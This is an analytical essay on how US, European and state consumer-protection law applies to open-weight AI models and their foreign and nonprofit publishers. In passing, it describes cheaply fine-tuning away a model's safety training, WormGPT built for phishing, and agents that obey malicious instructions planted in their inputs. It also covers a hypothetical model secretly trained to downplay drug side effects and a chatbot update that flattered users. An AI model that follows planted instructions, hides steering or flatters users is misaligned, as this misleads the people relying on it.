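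Causation is also harder to prove, because the start-up changed the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training, though not as much. So the laboratory could say, perhaps correctly, that its own version gave the right dose. The FTC would want to test both versions on the same questions.

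Even if the fault lay in the original model, Section 5(n) requires the FTC to weigh the injury against benefits to consumers and to competition. A free model can have large benefits of both kinds, since hospitals, researchers and small companies may all use it. The FTC's case would be much stronger if the laboratory had known before release that the model often recommended dangerous doses and had promoted it for medical use anyway. The injury would then be predictable, and a parent using an app has no practical way to inspect the model inside it.

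#### The hosting site

Section 230 of the Communications Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A file of weights and its model card are probably "information" in this sense, though this is largely untested. A website that hosts them would therefore have a strong defence even if the card was false.

The defence covers only other people's material. In 2009 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to Accusearch, a website that sold private telephone records, because the company had paid researchers to obtain them. If the host in the example put its own "medically verified" badge on the model, it would be making that claim itself. Its defence would also be weaker if it ran the model for visitors, because its own computers would then produce the answers.

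The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires sites that carry users' content to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty, even against nonprofits. But the duty covers only the images, so a site could comply and still host a model that people use to make them.

#### The start-up

The start-up is by far the easiest to charge. It sells to the public for profit, it chose to offer dosage advice, and it had the last chance to test the app. If it relied on the model card to advertise the app as physician-tested, it still made that claim to parents itself. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

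Workado marketed its detector of AI-written text as having been developed using a wide range of material, including blog posts. In its case against the company, the FTC said the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing. A company that builds on someone else's weights has to find out about such limits before it advertises.

The company that is easiest to charge with a violation may also be the least able to pay. An app maker with six employees can close within a month of receiving an FTC demand. The model would still be online, and other app makers could build on it without being bound by anything the FTC had obtained against the first one.

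#### The father and his daughter

The father is clearly a consumer because he paid for the app and relied on it. His daughter paid for nothing and read no advertisement, but her injury can still count in an unfairness case, as the danger to small children did in the razor blade case. They could sue on their own behalf only under state law, and the laboratory would argue there too that the start-up had changed the model.

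### Supplying others with the means to deceive

Nobody downstream meant any harm in the dosage example, but often somebody does. The FTC then has a theory, called means-and-instrumentalities liability, for pursuing the supplier as well as the wrongdoer. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a federal appeals court held that those who give others the means to mislead the public violate Section 5 themselves.

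The FTC tried this theory on an AI tool in its 2024 case against the writing service Rytr. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of customer reviews, in some cases within a single month, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The FTC alleged that producing fake reviews was likely the only use of Rytr's review-generating feature, and Rytr agreed to stop offering it.

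The FTC set aside its order against Rytr on December 22, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told the agency to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two sitting commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, concluded that the complaint did not describe a violation. They listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for someone else's deception and found that none applied to Rytr.

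A supplier can be liable if it gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The standard example is Regina, a vacuum cleaner maker that supplied shops with inflated list prices. The Boston laboratory is in a worse position than Rytr because it wrote the false statement about physicians itself, whereas the FTC had not accused Rytr of writing anything deceptive. If the laboratory expected app makers to repeat the statement to their customers, its model card would be much like Regina's price list.

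A supplier can also be liable if its product is inherently deceptive. The commissioners thought it plainly wrong to call a product with a legitimate use inherently deceptive, and even the complaint had accepted that an honest customer might want a first draft of a review. A general-purpose language model has so many legitimate uses that the FTC could not prove it inherently deceptive. The FTC might succeed against a model fine-tuned only to imitate one bank's fraud department.

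Finally, a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the product to deceive. Rytr's records showed that some users had produced huge numbers of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew they were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had posted the reviews. The publisher of a popular open-weight model usually knows less about its users than Rytr did, and may have only a download count.

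The commissioners also rejected the claim that Rytr's service was unfair. They found that the complaint did not adequately allege injury and noted that almost all tools have legal and illegal uses. They repeated Ferguson's objection that the 2024 theory would condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers", or any other tool that someone might use for a false advertisement.

The comparison with pencils works well enough for a writing assistant. It works less well for a powerful model, because developers routinely train models to refuse requests such as writing a fraudulent letter, and pencil makers have no equivalent safeguard. A publisher of weights could answer that this training does little good when users can remove it cheaply. That is a fair answer to a complaint about missing safeguards, but it is also a reason to be more careful about which models to publish at all.

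#### Who is still exposed after Rytr

The Rytr order still leaves sellers who promote a tool for fraud at serious risk of liability. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot whose seller advertised it on a criminal forum. It was reportedly built on GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI's volunteers had released for free two years earlier. A seller who tells customers that a chatbot is good for phishing can hardly claim not to know how they will use it. EleutherAI had no dealings with the seller and had published a model with many other uses, so the FTC would have no case against it under the order, even if it had made a profit.

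A software maker can also lose its protection by telling users how to misuse its product. In 2008 the FTC sued CyberSpy, which sold a program that secretly recorded what people typed. The company had shown buyers how to disguise the program as a harmless file, such as a photograph, and email it to the person they wanted to watch.

The knowledge requirement oddly favours open release over closed release. In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) accused OpenAI of supplying other companies with the means for unfair and deceptive practices, partly through its API, the paid connection that lets them build on its models. Under the Rytr order, that accusation would fail unless OpenAI knew or should have known what particular customers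 were doing. OpenAI can keep records of how customers use the API and close their accounts. If it published the same model's weights, it would see much less of how people used the model and so would have a better defence.

This theory gives the FTC the least leverage over releases that nobody can monitor. That isn't a good reason to publish weights, and probably no developer has published them for that reason.

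How long the Rytr order will matter is uncertain. Hinch Newman's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* suggests that the order may have significantly limited this theory of liability. Companies can surely infer from it what the present FTC will not do. But Rytr had agreed to the reversal, so nobody argued against it, and no judge reviewed it. A later Commission could read the same old cases more broadly.

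### The FTC's statements on open weights and accuracy

In July 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC, its technology staff wrote in a post called "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" that open-weights models could encourage innovation, lower costs and give consumers more choice, but that people could misuse them. The post was mainly about competition. It created no exemption from Section 5, and as a staff post it did not bind the commissioners.

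The FTC later took the post down, along with at least two others on AI from Khan's time, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*. The AI Action Plan that led to the Rytr reversal also encourages developers to release open models, so the removal doesn't show that the agency had turned against them.

The FTC's most relevant current document is its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses AI systems that secretly sacrifice accuracy to other goals. According to the official notice, it applies to "companies that market" AI systems. Neither the notice nor the main law firm analyses describe a separate rule for publishers of weights. How the FTC treats a publisher therefore seems to depend on how it promotes the model rather than on whether it releases the weights.

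The proposal's reasoning fits finished services better than raw weights. The FTC argues that AI companies have led users to expect the most accurate answer a system can give. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* reports that the FTC cited one developer's finding that, more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI output without checking it. People who download weights are more likely to test them, and many download them because they want to change how the model behaves.

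The law firms expect the policy to apply to more than the original developer. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* says it would cover any company that promotes or licenses an AI system or makes claims about its accuracy. Read literally, that includes most publishers of open weights, who release their models under a licence. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that a company that fine-tunes a leading model for its customers could be at risk even if it can't control many features of the underlying model.

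Suppose the Boston laboratory had secretly trained its model to play down the side effects of certain drugs, and the start-up did not know. The proposal targets deliberate steering, which only the laboratory did. But if the start-up advertised its app as unbiased, it could still be liable, because the claim would be false and ordinary deception law does not excuse an honest mistake.

The proposal would let companies avoid liability by telling users about the other goals, as long as the disclosure is prominent and persistent. Arnold & Porter note that a statement buried in the terms of service may not be enough. Disclosure is harder with open weights, because the parent using the app will never see even a full disclosure in the laboratory's model card. Only the start-up can put a notice on the screen. The laboratory could require such a notice in its licence, but would then have to find out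 who was ignoring the requirement.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) oppose the proposal and argue that Section 5 covers what companies claim about their products and does not let the FTC decide what an AI system should answer. They suggest that Congress or the states could instead require model cards that state plain facts, like nutrition labels. This would suit open weights fairly well, because many publishers already write such cards and developers read them. The groups also point out that a policy statement lacks the force of law. If the FTC sued a publisher of weights, it would still have to prove deception under the statute.

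### Why an order cannot recall the copies

If a model turns out to be dangerous after its weights are published, the developer can't withdraw it the way it could withdraw a model running on its own servers. The weights are a file that works without any connection to the developer, and copies work as well as the original. In April 2025, OpenAI was able to withdraw a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much within days because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

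A developer cannot take back model weights once other people have downloaded them. In 2023, Meta released the first version of its large language model, LLaMA, only to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people all over the world already had them. A year later, Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face, but other users had the file and uploaded it again.

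An FTC order against a publisher would have the same problem. It would bind the company and those working with it, but not an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights. The FTC could seek a separate order against a company that used the weights unlawfully, but it has no general power to order the public to delete a file. The publisher could not always revoke the licence either, because some popular licences, including Apache 2.0, are irrevocable for anyone who follows their terms.

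The FTC has made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app maker Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. That remedy works when the company has the only copies. If the company has published the weights, people who downloaded them could still have the model after the company deletes its own copies.

An FTC order could still help developers who want to act responsibly, though it would not stop a fraudster who prefers the old version from using it. In the Java case, Oracle had to warn people about old versions on their computers and offer a way to remove them. The FTC could similarly make a laboratory correct its model card, take down its own download page, write to any downloaders whose addresses it had, and test its next model before making claims about it.

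The best time to stop a harmful release is therefore before it happens, and Section 13(b) allows the FTC to seek an injunction that early. But the agency would have to know about the release in advance and have evidence of likely injury before anyone outside the laboratory had used the model. The developer's lawyers would call the injury speculative, as D-Link's did, and by the time the FTC could prove them wrong, it would be too late to recover the weights.

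### How European law treats free software

European lawmakers have dealt with free software more explicitly than Congress has. Their rules give consumers rights when digital products are faulty, but limit those rights when nobody has paid for them.

The EU's 2019 Digital Content Directive applies when a consumer pays for digital content and, in most cases, when the consumer provides personal data instead. If the content does not do what the supplier promised, or what a consumer could reasonably expect, the consumer can demand a fix and may be able to cancel the contract. The directive excludes software under a free and open-source licence if the consumer pays nothing and the supplier uses any personal data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

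Some open-weight models don't fit that exclusion. Some publishers require a name and date of birth before a download, and some use licences that many programmers would not call open source because they prohibit certain uses. This rarely matters for weights, because the directive protects only individuals acting outside their trade or profession. The engineers at the Ohio start-up would have no rights under it, but the FTC could treat their company as a consumer.

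The 2024 Product Liability Directive would help the injured child much more. It applies to products that reach the EU market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. A person who suffers physical injury can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, even if they did not buy the product. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract, including through a disclaimer in a licence.

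This directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble explains that a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the software. If a charity published the medical model and the start-up sold its app in France, the family could claim against the start-up but not the charity.

The outcome is less clear if a large company publishes the model for free to attract customers to its other services. The preamble treats a supply as commercial when it is made in exchange for money, or for personal data used for more than improving the software. A download that requires neither could still be part of a commercial strategy. Courts may also have to decide whether weights are software, because the preamble distinguishes software from information.

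The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses price as its main test and has no special rule for open source. Its guarantees of satisfactory quality and fitness for purpose apply to digital content that the consumer paid for, or got free with something else they had to pay for. But even when a trader supplies digital content for free, if it does so under a contract and the content damages the consumer's device or other digital content because the trader failed to take reasonable care, the trader must repair the damage or pay compensation. This remedy would cover a laptop damaged by a free model, but not an injury to a child who took the wrong dose of a medicine.

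These exclusions do not generally permit misleading claims. The EU and the UK have separate laws against misleading commercial practices, and those laws can apply to a business that promotes a free product to consumers. The comparison with the US is slightly awkward because the FTC uses one law, Section 5, against both false claims and some dangerous products.

The case for excluding free software is clearest for volunteers. A volunteer who shares a useful program earns nothing from its success, so even a small chance of an enormous legal claim would be a good reason to keep it private. Researchers would also lose, because they need published models to study how AI systems fail. A company that turns free software into a product knows what customers will use it for. Unlike the volunteer, it can test for that use, buy insurance and charge enough to cover the cost.

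Much of this applies poorly to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and gives away the weights to weaken competitors or sell computing services. Such a company can afford tests and insurance. It also knows things about the training data that no app maker can discover from the weights. If only the app maker is liable and it has gone out of business, the injured person bears the losses from a release that served the larger company's business.

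The Product Liability Directive's approach seems the most sensible of the three, because liability depends on whether the supplier was acting commercially, and a free release isn't automatically exempt. This protects EleutherAI's volunteers without necessarily protecting a corporation that publishes weights as part of its business strategy. But the directive compensates people after an injury, and neither it nor the FTC can get released weights back.

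## Developers based outside the United States

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to use. It also offered the model in a free chatbot app, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within about a week. DeepSeek told users in its privacy policy that it kept their data on servers in China.

If DeepSeek misled its American users, the FTC Act would cover what it did. It would be much harder to make the company answer questions, obey an order or pay anything.

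### What Congress added in 2006

The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 added a test for foreign conduct to the FTC Act, in Section 5(a)(4). The section covers unfair or deceptive practices involving foreign commerce if they cause, or are likely to cause, reasonably foreseeable injury within the United States, or if they involve material conduct there.

The injury test can reach a foreign developer with American users. A company in Hangzhou that falsely tells American parents its chatbot is safe for children can easily foresee that some of them will believe it. The conduct test matters mostly for American developers with users abroad. If a California laboratory lied only to customers in Brazil, the FTC could still act, because it did the lying in California.

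Even before the 2006 amendment, the FTC Act defined commerce to include trade with foreign nations, and in *Branch v. FTC* (1944) a federal appeals court let the agency act against a Chicago correspondence school that misled students in Latin America. But courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and the amendment removed most of the doubt about whether the FTC Act applies abroad.

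It also gave the FTC all its usual remedies in foreign cases, "including restitution to domestic or foreign victims". In the *AMG* case, the FTC cited this amendment as a sign that Congress approved of its seeking refunds under Section 13(b), but the Supreme Court rejected this argument. Refunds are therefore at least as hard to get from a foreign developer as from an American one.

Much of the 2006 Act is about cooperation with foreign law enforcement agencies. The FTC may share confidential files with them and use its investigative powers on their behalf, even when the conduct would be legal in the United States. Before helping, it must consider whether the other agency would do the same in return, whether helping would harm the American public interest, and whether the practice injures a significant number of people. With the State Department's approval, it can also negotiate agreements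 for mutual help, but the Act doesn't oblige any foreign government to help the FTC.

### An expiry date in 2027

These provisions are due to expire on September 30, 2027. Congress has extended them before, but the most recent extension, in 2020, came three weeks after they had lapsed. The U.S. Congress text of the FTC Act has a footnote explaining that Congress technically could not extend an expired law, but the editors kept the provisions because Congress probably intended to extend them. A foreign developer could argue that they ended in 2020, but a judge would probably disagree because Congress clearly meant to extend them.

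In 2023, the FTC asked Congress to make the law permanent. It pointed out that cross-border complaints had grown from less than 1% of fraud reports thirty years earlier to more than 11% in 2022. Miller (2026) reported in *Cross-border fraud crackdown an ongoing priority, FTC tells Congress* that the agency had repeated the request.

There is little public sign of progress on renewal. On September 1, 2026, a House subcommittee approved a different bill that would have the FTC help set up a task force on scams, according to FedScoop's *House advances bill putting ‘undermined’ FTC at center of scam-fighting efforts*. At the same meeting, Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, complained that the Trump administration had weakened the FTC.

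If the 2006 Act expired, the FTC could probably still sue a foreign company that deceived Americans, by relying on the older definition of commerce and cases like *Branch*. But it would lose its special authority to share files with foreign agencies and to investigate on their behalf. That loss could matter more in practice, because foreign agencies are less likely to help an agency that can offer nothing in return.

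### Where a case against a foreign developer can fail

#### Jurisdiction over the company

A court can decide a case against a defendant only if it has power over that defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. Under a test from 1945, a company based elsewhere must have "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits. This usually means that the company deliberately did business there and that the claim is connected to that business. Many federal courts applied much the same test to claims under federal law, though they often counted contacts with the whole country.

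In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that approach for some federal cases. American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. A 2019 federal law treated both organizations as having consented to such lawsuits if they made certain payments to imprisoned attackers or the families of dead attackers, or conducted certain activities in the United States. A federal appeals court had held that this law violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

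The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the minimum contacts test serves partly to keep states from intruding on one another's authority. That concern does not apply to the federal government, and the Constitution lets it act abroad. The Fifth Amendment therefore allows a more flexible test than the one that binds state courts.

The new test matters only where a federal statute authorizes jurisdiction. Section 13(b) is a good candidate because it lets the FTC serve court papers on a defendant "wherever it may be found". The law firm article *A New Reach for RICO and Antitrust Plaintiffs* argues that the reasoning in *Fuld* extends beyond terrorism to racketeering and antitrust claims under statutes that allow nationwide service. The same argument would work for FTC claims.

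But Roberts declined to say in *Fuld* how far federal courts' jurisdiction extends. He stressed that the 2019 law applied to two named organizations and one narrow kind of claim, and contrasted it with a law that brought in "any run-of-the-mill private defendant". The government had asked the Court not to abolish territorial limits altogether, partly because other countries might start putting Americans on trial in the same way. A foreign AI developer is a fairly ordinary private defendant, so it could argue that *Fuld* does not settle whether US courts have jurisdiction over it.

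*Fuld* probably makes no difference for DeepSeek's app. A company that offers an app in the US store and opens accounts for hundreds of thousands of Americans already has the contacts with the country that the old test requires. *Fuld* would help the FTC more against a laboratory that only uploads weights to a public website and doesn't try to attract American users. State courts still have to apply the old test. A federal appeals court has held that the local courts of the District of Columbia do too, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*.

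#### Delivering the papers

Even if a court has jurisdiction, the FTC has to deliver the complaint legally. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad, but objects to service by mail. The FTC would normally have to translate the papers into Chinese and send them through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. China may refuse a request it thinks would infringe its sovereignty or security. It could also argue that the treaty doesn't apply because a case brought by a government agency is not a "civil or commercial" matter.

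Having to serve court papers abroad can delay a case a great deal, but it seldom defeats one. In 2013 a federal judge in New York let the FTC use email and Facebook to serve defendants in India whom it accused of running a technical support scam. American judges have disagreed about whether the Hague Service Convention permits email service on companies in China. The convention allows a court to enter judgment under certain conditions if six months pass without confirmation that the papers arrived.

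#### Getting evidence

If a foreign company ignores a civil investigative demand, the federal court in Washington can enforce it, provided that court has jurisdiction over the company. But since 2021 Chinese law has prohibited companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval. The Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case about two French aircraft makers, that such a law doesn't stop an American court from ordering a company to produce documents. The court can punish a refusal, for example by treating a disputed fact as proven, though that threat works best against a company that has appeared in court to defend itself.

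How hard it is to investigate a foreign developer depends on the claim being checked. FTC staff in Washington could download a chatbot app, record where it sends data, and compare the results with the privacy policy. But they would need the developer's internal records to find out whether it ran the safety tests it advertised, and those records would be very hard to get from a Chinese company.

The FTC is also a civil agency, so it cannot bring criminal charges or issue search and arrest warrants, as it told Congress in January (FTC, 2026). It can refer evidence of a crime to the Justice Department, but another country would rarely extradite an executive over a misleading advertisement.

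#### Collecting money and enforcing orders

A developer that ignores the lawsuit will probably lose by default, but this may not cost it much. In an early case under the 2006 Act, the FTC won a $15.15 million default judgment against Lance Atkinson, who ran a global spam network, according to Dark Reading's *FTC Report Says SAFE WEB Act Is Working*. Atkinson had admitted his part in the network to the authorities in his home country, New Zealand, and had paid them about $80,000.

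Courts in most countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties. Chinese courts have recognized some American judgments between private parties, but asking them to enforce an FTC order that tells a Chinese developer how to run its business would be very different. The 2006 Act lets FTC lawyers help the Justice Department with litigation in foreign courts. However, the FTC told Congress that it had not gone to court abroad over ransomware or the related cyberattacks covered by its 2026 report.

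The FTC would therefore look for assets in the United States. DeepSeek's app is free, so Apple would hold no sales revenue from it. DeepSeek charges businesses for access to its models through an API, and some of that money may pass through American payment companies, but the FTC would have to find it and get a court order before it left the country. If DeepSeek then disobeyed an injunction, a judge could fine it for contempt, but the FTC would have to collect that fine too.

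### Pressure through American companies

A foreign developer usually depends on American companies to reach American users. Apple and Google distribute its app, a cloud company may host its website, and a card network handles its payments. These companies have offices and assets in the United States and generally obey court orders.

The FTC has used that dependence before. In 2009 it accused Pricewert, an internet provider whose operators were overseas, of hosting spam and other criminal material. A federal judge ordered the companies that connected Pricewert to the internet to disconnect it, so the FTC did not have to catch anyone abroad.

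A warning is sometimes enough to get a foreign company's apps taken down. In 2019 FTC staff told Wildec, a Ukrainian company, that its dating apps seemed to let children as young as 12 use them and that adults could contact those children. Apple and Google then removed the apps from their stores.

The agency has no general power to order an app store to drop a product, though. If the developer disobeyed an injunction, a store that had only carried the app for years could argue that it wasn't helping the developer disobey, and it might also have a defence under Section 230.

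In 2024 Congress passed a separate law to make app stores and hosting companies stop supporting TikTok, with penalties of up to $5,000 for each user. The Commerce Department also has stronger powers than the FTC in this area. That same year it used rules on technology from foreign adversaries to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. Both measures were based on national security, and neither required proof that anyone had deceived a consumer.

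Removing an AI app from app stores would stop most new downloads, but the developer's website would still be available. Payment companies have little leverage over a free chatbot. Neither app stores nor payment companies could do anything about copies of the model's weights.

### Why the FTC won against Ashley Madison

The FTC's best-known success against a foreign internet company was its 2016 case against Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating website for people seeking affairs. Hackers had stolen users' personal details from the site the year before. The law firm Orrick (2023), summarizing a later FTC report on cross-border fraud, describes a case about account and profile information belonging to more than 36 million people, which matches the Ashley Madison breach.

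The FTC and a group of states accused the company of poor security and of deceiving customers by attracting men with fake profiles of women, displaying a security award it had not won, and charging $19 to delete a profile while keeping some of the information. The company settled and agreed to set up a security programme that outsiders would assess.

Several things made the FTC's settlement with Ashley Madison possible. The Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners were investigating the same breach, and the 2006 Act let the FTC exchange information with both. The Canadian government has no interest in protecting a company from that kind of inquiry. Ashley Madison also earned its money from subscriptions, many of them sold to Americans, so it had good reason to settle with a regulator that could disrupt its US business.

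Even so, the company paid only $1.6 million of a $17.5 million judgment because it could not afford the rest. The FTC's main gain from the case was the change in the company's conduct.

Chinese companies also settle when they want to keep selling to Americans. In 2025 Apitor, which makes toy robots, settled FTC claims that its app had let another Chinese company collect children's locations without parental consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the company did not have to pay because of its finances. Apitor sells physical toys to American families and could lose that market, so it has more reason to settle than a developer that gives its product away.

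### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek distributes R1 in two ways, and the FTC would be dealing with different companies in each case.

Someone who uses the app sends every question to DeepSeek. The company controls the answers, stores the conversations and can change the service at any time. The FTC could treat the free app much as it treated the flashlight app that shared people's locations. The FTC might also have a data security case, because in January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database containing chat histories open to anyone on the internet. If DeepSeek had promised to protect those chats, the complaint would resemble many of the 90 or more data security cases the FTC has brought.

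Someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. Many people instead use the model through an American company. Microsoft and Amazon both offered R1 on their cloud services within days of the app's success, and the search company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. If one of these companies made a false claim about the model, the FTC could sue it in the United States. In a case against DeepSeek itself, the FTC would face both the usual difficulties of a free release and those of pursuing a company abroad.

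Open weights make it possible to gather some evidence about a model without the developer's cooperation. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that it had run on its own computers. It found that AI agents built on the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The FTC could use similar tests to check what DeepSeek says about its models, and DeepSeek couldn't prevent them by withholding documents. The tests wouldn't show what the company knew before the release or what it does with users' chats.

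#### Action in the United States

Much of the early American response treated DeepSeek as a threat to government security. The Navy told its personnel in January 2025 not to use it, and parts of the Commerce Department later banned it from their devices. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices. In April 2025 a House committee on China published a report accusing the company of sending Americans' data to China and evading export controls. These measures protected government computers or informed Congress, but ordinary users could still download the app.

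Texas also turned to consumer law. In February 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced an investigation of DeepSeek's privacy practices and told the company it was violating the state's data privacy act. He also demanded that Apple and Google provide their analysis of the app and whatever DeepSeek had submitted to get it into their stores. This was a sensible way to begin, because Apple and Google could not plausibly ignore him.

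#### The Italian case

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

The AGCM, Italy's competition authority, also enforces consumer law. In June 2025 it opened a case against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly about "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that AI systems produce. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that such a failure could be an unfair commercial practice under three articles of the Italian Consumer Code.

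This time DeepSeek negotiated, and on January 5, 2026, the AGCM announced that it had ended the case in exchange for binding commitments, according to Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026). DeepSeek agreed to put a permanent notice in Italian below the box where users type, telling them to check the accuracy of its answers. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) reported that the company would also give clearer warnings before people register or buy, and would invest in technology to reduce false answers, while recognizing that nobody can yet prevent them entirely.

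The authority did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law. It imposed no fine, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) confirms, but DeepSeek could face one if it breaks its commitments. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek has 90 days to carry out the commitments, while The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reports a 120-day period for all three companies.

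The Italian case is good evidence that a consumer agency can get a concession from a Chinese developer that has no obvious need to cooperate. But the AGCM asked for very little. An on-screen notice is easy to add, and anyone can check for it by opening the app. DeepSeek did not have to compensate users, hand over its safety test results or withhold a model. The FTC could probably obtain a similar notice in a settlement, but it should not take the Italian result as a sign that DeepSeek would accept more.

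The commitments apply to DeepSeek's websites and apps, not to chatbots that Italian companies build on the free weights.

### A French developer

The AGCM brought a similar case against Mistral, a French company that also offers a chatbot and publishes the weights of some of its models. It closed that case on February 17, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy* (2026). Both companies chose to cooperate, and Mistral accepted much the same duties as DeepSeek, so the developer's home country made little difference in Italy.

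The difference would appear if they refused to comply, and it would be larger in an American case. Mistral has an office in California and distributes models through Microsoft, so the FTC would have staff to contact and perhaps money to freeze. France accepts service by post under the Hague Service Convention, which saves months. Mistral also competes for large American business customers, who might not sign a contract with a company that was defying a federal court.

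Gathering evidence in France can be difficult because French law restricts what companies may give to foreign investigators. The French aircraft makers relied on that law in the 1987 Supreme Court case. A French court would probably also refuse to collect an FTC penalty, and no treaty between France and the United States requires either country to enforce the other's judgments.

But the FTC could ask the French consumer protection authority for help, and could offer its own files and investigative powers in return while the 2006 Act remains in force. French law also prohibits misleading commercial practices, so if Mistral had made the same false claim to customers in Paris and Chicago, the French authority could bring its own case in France, where it can enforce the result. European regulators have further powers over Mistral under the EU's AI Act.

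## What state attorneys general can reach

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most states also prohibit unfair ones. Many of these laws use the wording of Section 5 of the FTC Act, but few include the Act's definition of a corporation as a body that works for profit. A state attorney general may therefore be able to sue a nonprofit AI developer that the FTC can't.

States can also get money more easily than the FTC, which cannot get civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. In most states, the attorney general can ask for civil penalties in the first lawsuit.

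### How the state laws differ

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", in section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code. Section 17201 applies it to corporations and associations whether or not they seek a profit, but the conduct still has to be a business practice. In 2012 a California appeals court refused to apply the law to a homeowners' association in a dispute over an election, but said it might apply if the association sold products or services. Since California voters changed the law in 2004, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue, but the attorney general doesn't have to show any such loss.

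The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services by purchase or lease (Business and Commerce Code, section 17.45). Private plaintiffs have to meet that definition, but the attorney general, who sues under section 17.47, does not. He can act against deception in the "distribution" of a good or service as well as in its sale. He could therefore sue over a false claim about free model weights, while a Texan who downloaded them probably could not. But he has no general power over practices that are unfair without being deceptive, so he could not use this law against careless testing unless the developer had misled somebody about it.

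Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act covers nonprofits most clearly. Section 501.203 of the Florida Statutes defines trade or commerce to include "any nonprofit or not-for-profit person or activity" and providing or distributing something "by sale, rental, or otherwise". However, section 501.212 excludes claims for personal injury or death, and claims for damage to property that was not part of the consumer transaction, even when the attorney general brings them.

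Courts had read section 349 of New York's General Business Law to cover only conduct aimed at consumers generally, which excluded many private disputes between businesses. An amendment that took effect in February 2026 lets the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, whether or not they are aimed at consumers. The amendment did not give private plaintiffs the same power.

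The Kansas Consumer Protection Act is much narrower. It covers deception in connection with a "consumer transaction", which section 50-624 of the Kansas Statutes defines as a sale or other disposition "for value" within the state, or a solicitation for one. This limit applies to the attorney general as well as private plaintiffs.

| State law | Can it cover a nonprofit? | Purchase or consumer transaction needed? | Does that limit bind the attorney general? | Out-of-state conduct |
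|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Unfair Competition Law | Yes, for business practices | No, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property | No | Yes, if it harms Californians |
| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Yes, in trade or commerce | Private plaintiffs must have sought or made a purchase or lease | No | Yes, if the trade affects Texans, even indirectly |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | Yes, expressly | No purchase, but there must be trade or commerce | Yes, as to trade or commerce | Yes, if it affects people in Florida |
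| New York General Business Law, section 349 | Yes, in business or when providing a service | No purchase, but private plaintiffs must show consumer-oriented conduct | No, since February 2026 | Yes, if the deception happens in New York |
| Kansas Consumer Protection Act | Yes, if it regularly deals in consumer transactions | A transaction for value, or a solicitation for one | Yes | Yes, if the sale or solicitation is in Kansas |

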